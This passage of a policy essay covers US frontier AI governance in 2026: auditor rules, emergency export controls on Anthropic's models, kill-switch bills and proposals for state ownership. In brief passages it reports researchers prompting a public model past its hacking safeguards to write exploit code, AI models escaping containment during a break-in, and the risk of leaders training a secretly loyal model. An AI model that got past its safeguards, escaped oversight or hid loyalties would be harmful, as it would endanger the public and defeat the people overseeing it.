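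Another objection is that companies will hire the most lenient auditor, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The FRONTIER Act forbids financial ties between a company and its auditor, and it also forbids any payment that depends on the audit's results. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, and companies still choose which auditor to hire.

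Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this. Auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and occasionally checked were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. Inspectors can measure smoke much more easily than the danger of an AI model, so the checks might work less well for AI.

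*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that an insurer owned by the AI companies enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each company would have a financial reason to object if the insurer was too lenient with a rival, but all of them would benefit from standards that were lenient to everyone.

### Who gains from the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking for rules that resemble what they already do. A power to withdraw models would also suit companies that sell closed models, because developers of open-weight models can't recall them.

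The spending thresholds weaken this accusation, because they put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with no revenue would have to file only model and incident reports, even if it spent $3 billion a year. Anthropic's framework would cover that start-up fully. Anthropic also wants fines to rise with global revenue, so it could face larger fines as it grows.

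One detail of Anthropic's framework favours developers. Like California's law, it would require them to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and would give them 15 days. It therefore probably wouldn't cover the break-ins of 2026 either. The FRONTIER Act requires a report of any loss of control within 72 hours, but doesn't define the term.

Capture can also happen after a law passes. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or would like to. Anthropic suggests waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers are still independent. These measures would make capture easier to notice, but they would not prevent it.

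### Internal use and compute thresholds

A law that applies only at release would not cover a company's internal use of its newest model, which may last for months. Martin and Kelly (2026) address this problem in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security. They argue that the law can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

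The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but companies write the quarterly summaries themselves and needn't include any particular measurements. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, is more specific about automated research. It proposes that companies report auditable figures every quarter, describe how much humans still oversee the work, and disclose any major change within four business days. If AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, the government would hear about it in days instead of months. The reports would be confidential, so the public would have to trust officials to act on them.

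Compute thresholds have a different weakness, because they go out of date as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review its threshold every two years but allows only increases. Raising the threshold makes sense if cheaper hardware lets many companies train harmless models above 10^26 operations. But if models trained with fewer operations gain dangerous abilities, lowering the threshold would require a new law.

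If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 would last about 15 months longer than one ten times higher. Anthropic therefore proposes yearly reviews and perhaps an eventual switch to thresholds based on what models can do. Companies would then have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, which takes more work but fits the law's purpose better.

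### Relying on existing law

Some opponents think this whole system is unnecessary. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, medical regulators can assess AI that diagnoses patients, and courts can award damages when a product hurts someone. They want Congress to give existing agencies more AI experts instead of creating a new office to oversee verifiers. They also argue that existing agencies already know their industries, while a new office would have to learn about them as it wrote the rules.

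The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues, however, that rules about how AI is used can be as burdensome as rules for models, and often much more so. A rule for AI in hiring can apply to every employer that uses it, while a rule for developers applies to a handful of companies.

Existing law also gives nobody the job of checking a frontier model for catastrophic risks before a crime or accident occurs. If a general-purpose model can explain how to make a virus, a medical regulator has no reason to examine it, and the police have no suspect. Sector law may well be enough for hiring software and diagnostic tools. The FRONTIER Act addresses the lack of checks on frontier models and leaves most other matters alone, since states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws.

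## Emergency powers and the American orders of 2026

No American law specifically authorizes officials to block a dangerous AI model. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted models anyway, using procurement and export laws that Congress had written for other dangers. Nobody formally declared an emergency, but officials acted quickly, mostly in private and without asking Congress, as governments often do in emergencies.

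### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

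In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which it had never done to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

A federal court in San Francisco suspended one designation in March, and Judge Rita Lin struck it down in August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even though it had just called the company a risk.

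In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case lets an agency exclude a supplier if somebody might sabotage or manipulate the agency's information technology. The agency must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying from the company. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

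In his majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

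Like any other customer, the government may choose what it buys, but a supply-chain designation also limits what its contractors may use and damages the company's reputation with everyone else. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, but they give opposite impressions of the government's motives. The dispute was still in court when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, and some people saw that action as further punishment.

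### The executive order of June 2

Mythos Preview's hacking skills prompted the White House to plan a review of new models that spring. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can let the government help choose those partners.

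The order says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, but it does not promise that no official will ever demand a licence. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and another says that the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against a model without breaking the order, even if companies had taken the order as a promise that they could release models freely.

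The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. The order provides no penalty for declining.

### The "is informed" letter

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, and their report reached the government.

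At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, even if they lived in America or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

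Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Those letters usually concern particular customers in China that might be helping to develop weapons, whereas the June letter covered every foreigner in the world.

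To justify that, the department had to stretch the law in several places:

- *The model is controlled technology.* Export rules had never treated a model itself this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An abandoned rule from January 2025 would have covered only its weights.
- *Using the model over the internet counts as receiving it.* In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked the power.
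- *Access for a foreigner in America is an export.* The law does treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Ohio as an export to the engineer's home country. But this "deemed export" rule applies only if the engineer receives the technology itself.
- *The danger justifies a worldwide rule.* The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. His letter also barred a British nurse from asking Fable 5 for a recipe.

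Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second claim particularly weak, because a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government's best answer is that foreign companies could use their access to copy the model through distillation. But people can also work out a program's source code from the version they run on their computers, and the deemed export rule does not cover that version.

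Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to make a restricted product. This argument avoids the problem of access, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

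An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had tested their legality.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation. Asked about a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reports. He said such assessments came from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the government did not publish one.

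Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had also objected to the standard for a recall, arguing that every developer's safeguards have gaps, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

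This is a company's account of its own product, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But the account is specific enough for others to check, which the government's isn't. The point about other models also matters because removing Fable 5 could prevent only the harm that other public models didn't already make possible.

Outsiders disagreed about who was to blame. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its models as too dangerous to release. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic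 had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get its models back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### The settlement and GPT-5.6

On June 26 the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised to give the government early access to future models and to provide computing power for tests. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

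OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. On June 26 it gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from two White House offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

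Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have cooperated willingly at first and under pressure later.

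On July 8 the administration cleared GPT 5.6 for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The model went on general release the next day.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review. The White House said the agencies met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would leave out the cheaper open models.

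In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

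The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears. These reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the list of participating agencies or the way to contest a decision, and a start-up needs to see the framework to plan a release around it.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June letter in effect turned a voluntary review into licensing. The Center is close to the Democratic Party, but a think tank that is not, the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026).

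Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it sells, and an authority can refuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence and needed one three days later. OpenAI had no legal duty to ask permission, but it showed the government its model, limited the launch on request and waited 13 days. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. Given that statement, the review is hard to call entirely voluntary.

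An official doesn't have to use such a power often for companies to obey his requests. A small calculation shows how strong the threat might be. Suppose OpenAI cared only about how many days it could sell GPT-5.6. If it expected an order to last 18 days, like Anthropic's, waiting 13 days made sense only if the chance of such an order was above 72%. But the June letter had no end date, and if OpenAI feared a 90-day ban, a chance of about 15% was enough to justify waiting. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a sudden ban could have scared off investors.

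Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a mandatory licence by executive order alone, because the courts would have stopped him. That is probably right, but when a company agrees to a request, the courts have no order to strike down, so the informal system is harder to challenge than a formal one would be.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what the two companies faced in June and early July. It is less certain to fit later releases, because so little is known about the framework, and it doesn't fit open models if the reported exemption is real. In one respect the term makes the arrangement sound fairer than it was, because a drug company that applies for a licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, and in June AI companies could do neither.

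Discretion exercised in secret also invites abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who grants early access to a new model to one party's national committee but not to the other's, or who holds back a model that competes with one his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but without published decisions, nobody outside the government would know if it had.

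### The best case for the June order

The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

The export control law of 2018 covers emerging technologies and lets officials act without a public debate. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. The government then learned that researchers had got past some of the safeguards that kept those skills from the public. Late on a Friday, officials couldn't be sure that the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic believed. An unnecessary order would take a model away from customers for a few weeks, but a mistaken delay might have let attackers break into hospitals and banks, which nobody could have undone.

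Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The order also ended as a temporary measure should. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the government lifted the restriction within three weeks.

This is a strong argument for a pause of a few days, but a much weaker defence of the whole episode. The government could have asked Anthropic to block the technique over the weekend, and issued an order only if the company refused or failed. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer people. And once testers could see whether other models produced the same exploit, officials had less excuse for keeping their evidence private. Lack of time can explain why the first letter gave no details, but not why the government had still published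 none in July.

### Three theories of emergency power

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no law can list every future emergency or specify what each will require. Somebody must therefore decide that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and in his view that person holds the real power in the state, whatever the constitution provides. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and his theory would obviously appeal to dictators, but legal scholars still take the problem he raised seriously.

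The June order illustrates this on a small scale. One cabinet secretary, Lutnick, decided that the danger existed, how wide the restriction should be and when it was over. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, who is above the law, Lutnick claimed that an existing statute allowed what he did. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus calls this a *grey hole*, in which some legal rules apply but are too weak to constrain the government. He considers it worse in one way than open lawlessness, because it looks legal.

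Oren Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that when an emergency requires officials to break the law, they should break it openly, admit what they have done and let the public judge them. Voters, juries or the legislature can then approve the act or punish it. Gross prefers this to stretching a rule's meaning, because the broader reading remains after the emergency ends. The June letter illustrates his worry. Mayer Brown points out that if using a model over the internet is now an export, the government might require licences for many other cloud services.

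The June letter fails Gross's test because it was secret and Lutnick claimed to be acting within the law. But the theory has a serious weakness when the target is unpopular. The public may forgive an unlawful order against a company it dislikes, and the company will have lost its customers long before the next election.

Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which is about detention after terrorist attacks, proposes limiting emergency powers through legislative votes instead. The executive may act alone for about a week if the legislature is in session. After that, emergency powers lapse unless a majority of legislators approves them for two or three months. Each further two-month extension needs a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. In Congress, 80% means 80 senators and 348 representatives, so the minority party could eventually end an emergency by itself.

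Under these rules, the June order would have lapsed around June 19 unless Congress had voted to keep it. That might have been good for Fable 5, but the same rule would also end a well-founded restriction if Congress was too slow or divided to approve it. Congress passed no major AI law all year. Ackerman would probably reply that if a simple majority won't approve emergency powers within a week, the emergency isn't clear enough to justify them.

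### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could issue two kinds of order. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding.

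Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Congress receives a copy of the order. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 18 days would therefore cost up to $180 million, which is small for a company that investors had recently valued at $965 billion. But a wilful violation would also be a crime.

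Compared with the other approaches, the time limits look like this:

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Ackerman's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | No limit | 45 days | About a week |
| Who can extend it | No extension needed | The Secretary, for 90 days at a time | The legislature, by growing majorities |
| If nobody acts | The restriction continues | The restriction ends | The restriction ends |

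The FRONTIER Act leaves renewals to the official who issued the order. With one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, a Secretary could keep a model off the market for 405 days. The company could challenge each renewal, but Congress would not have to vote. Under Ackerman's scheme, the restriction would need 80% support in Congress after about six months.

### The 18 days under those rules

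The Act's time limits would not have helped Anthropic. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, almost four weeks longer than the real controls. The other safeguards would have worked very differently from one another:

| Safeguard | Effect between June 12 and June 30 |
|---|---|
| Written finding | None, because a provisional order doesn't need one |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary would have had to assert a much graver danger |
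| Notice and a chance to fix the problem | Required, unless the danger was too imminent |
| Stated basis and conditions for lifting | Required from the first day |
| Hearing, with the burden on the Secretary | Available, if officials could arrange it in time |
| Court review | Available, but perhaps too slow |
| Copy to Congress | Required |

The definition of catastrophic risk might have mattered most. For cyberweapons, the Act counts only help "not otherwise publicly available". If Anthropic's tests were right and eight other models could write the same exploit, the Secretary would have had trouble meeting that definition with the evidence in Amazon's report. He could have argued that the bypass pointed to a larger gap in the safeguards, but he would have had to convince someone with the power to reject that argument.

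Anthropic developed its filter in less than three weeks, so a chance to fix the problem first might have prevented the order. A Secretary who wanted to act at once could skip this step by calling the danger too imminent, and nobody would review that claim until afterwards. Anthropic would at least have known what to fix if the order had stated the conditions for lifting it, which was one of the things the four members of the House had to ask about.

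A court would probably have ruled too late. In March the San Francisco court suspended the supply-chain designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. At the same speed, a lawsuit filed on Monday, June 15, would have led to a ruling on July 2, two days after the government gave up. Appeals under the Act would go to the D.C. Circuit, which in September accepted the Pentagon's judgement about security. The burden on the Secretary might make its judges defer less.

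The government could also avoid all these safeguards by using export law. The Act would make its emergency orders the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But in June Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence instead, and a future Secretary could send another "is informed" letter on the same grounds. To prevent that, Congress would have to say that export law doesn't cover the ordinary use of a model over the internet, or apply the same safeguards to any order that takes a model off the market. The Center for American Progress favours the second option, with disclosure and court review whichever law the government uses.

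### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require some frontier developers to maintain a way to shut their models down (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or stop a model after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

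The bill combines a technical requirement with a legal power. The technical requirement is less controversial, since a developer needs to be able to stop its own model with or without a government order. Anthropic showed in June that it could turn off a closed model within hours, but a developer can't turn off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

A kill switch is also useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), which argues for the bill, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody noticed, better monitoring would have helped sooner than a power to order a shutdown. CyberScoop doubts that kill switches are a simple fix, and the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause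 it* (2026) argues that they would create a danger of their own. One such danger is that if hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, a mistaken order or a hacker with access to the switch could disable all of them at once.

If the power depends on a catastrophic incident, the government couldn't have used it against Fable 5, because no such incident had happened. That would make it less precautionary than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, and less useful against a danger that testers find before anyone is hurt. Neither bill was law in early December. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department was in charge, because a Homeland Security shutdown order could conflict with the FRONTIER Act's rule that emergency restrictions must come from Commerce.

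## State ownership, state direction and bans

An emergency order can stop a model, but the model's developer still decides what to build next. A government that owned the developer could make that decision too, choose who used the model and keep the profits. A ban would stop everyone, perhaps including the government, from building the most powerful systems.

A state can control an industry in several ways:

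| Form | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Takes over existing companies and runs them | American railways, 1917–1920 |
| Single government project | Brings the country's leading researchers and equipment together under its own direction | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| Part ownership | Holds shares, with or without votes | The American government's 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel |
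| Direction through contracts and finance | Steers private companies as their customer, lender or investor | Pentagon contracts with aircraft makers |
| Public alternative | Runs its own laboratory beside private ones | Public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore |

A public laboratory isn't extraordinary in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, even if the state owns all of it, because it restricts nobody. Forcing private laboratories to merge because of a future danger would be much more so, especially if a president did it without Congress.

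### The case for a government project

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the American government would have some kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He thought AI companies would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin.

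Aschenbrenner expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that start-ups couldn't protect it from Chinese spies and that their chief executives shouldn't command it, whereas the government already has a military chain of command, courts and elections. He also thought a single well-guarded project might keep enough of a lead over China to slow down when the work became dangerous.

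The government had no such project in December 2026, though the dates Aschenbrenner predicted hadn't passed. He was right that powerful people would discuss one. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth warned that he could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. Soon afterwards, Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. So far, though, the government has influenced the companies through contracts and export law and left them in private hands.

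In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. He objects that a bill Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. This reading is unfair because the threshold only determines when a special federal power applies, and ordinary law still covers smaller harms.

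Ackerman's point about secrecy is stronger. One senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10%, and outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. But inspectors with access to the laboratories could help answer that question without state ownership.

The comparison with weapons also supports controlling access more than it supports state ownership. Private companies build American fighter jets, and the government decides who may buy them. AI is harder to treat this way because the same model can be used to attack a power station and to do a small company's accounts. A state that took over a model because of its hacking ability would also be running a service that businesses use for accounting.

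### Sharing the profits

Some proposals for public ownership are mainly about money. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies' stock, payable in shares. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

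The fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But its money would be in shares. If it owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Otherwise it would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year, and it would gradually lose the votes that were supposed to give the public control.

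Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond 50%. It says executives can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair if they are right that AI will destroy the livelihoods of huge numbers of people. That answers the executives' complaint, but a tax on AI profits could also compensate workers, without making the government responsible for running the companies.

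OpenAI has floated a much smaller stake of 5%. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been privately pitching public ownership to officials well before Sanders announced his plan. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated that they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) explains that the government acquired its Intel shares under an existing law on chip subsidies, but a deal with AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

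Axios also points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the company's models. Suppose blocking a release would cut 10% from the value of a $965 billion company. The government would lose about $5 billion with a 5% stake and $48 billion with a 50% stake. The conflict created by a 5% stake may not matter much, since the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and governments tax cigarettes heavily while restricting their sale. But a 50% stake with half the votes would have the government regulating a business it partly ran, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed.

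Nationalisation could also follow a financial collapse. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. They expect the companies to struggle partly because Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. But if that is why the companies fail, the public will already have a cheap substitute and less reason to rescue them.

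### What a monopoly would lose

Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, calls outright government ownership of AI companies "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work, and that if the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose on political grounds which companies and technical methods to support. He would rather address concerns about AI with broad taxes and general regulations.

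History suggests that how well state direction works depends on the task. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years because everyone involved knew what they were trying to make. Nobody knows everything AI might be good for, so a single agency would probably miss many uses that competing companies would find. Thierer's argument is much less convincing against a non-voting 5% stake, which would leave the same companies competing. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) prefers that the state act as a referee and set up places where companies can test new tools.

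### Whether one project is safer than several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single project would end the race between American companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. But it would also end some useful rivalry, since competitors look for flaws in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By combining all its computers, the United States might gain a longer lead and use the extra months for safety work. But China might do the same, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pausing a project set up to beat China would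 also be politically difficult.

Having fewer projects could also reduce the overall risk. If each of three projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single project. However, competing laboratories often use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent, and a single project under pressure to win might have a higher risk than 5%.

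A single project would have the government's best defences and fewer systems to protect, but it would also attract more determined spies. Forethought doubts that better security requires a merger, because the government could help several companies protect their models or require them to meet a high standard.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When several companies build advanced AI, experts at one can recognise and expose abuses at another. Each company also has to sell good models to keep its customers, so the rest of society can use them. A single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. Its leaders might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice.

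This matters because a president who wants to seize power illegally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and some of them will refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Existing law may not offer much protection. Platformer notes the lack of legal limits on government use of AI and reports that three unions sued in October 2025, alleging that federal agencies used AI to monitor people's views on social media.

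Forethought concludes, though with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger. It thinks the design matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. This would work only if the project kept sharing models after it had become powerful enough to refuse.

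Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project run jointly by several countries. Such a project would at least spread control among governments, but it might also leave no strong competitor outside it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

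### Cowen's case for permanent interference

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks modest government interference could prevent a government takeover of AI companies. In *A simple model of AI governance*, a short March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any administration. But he predicts that if the government feels it has no control, it will "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting forms of interference that help with safety and give officials some control, and a feeling of control, but not too much.

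Cowen's advice depends on his claim that a limited role will satisfy officials. It doesn't really depend on trusting companies more than governments, because if both are dangerous when nobody can check them, that is also a reason to give the government a say while leaving the companies independent.

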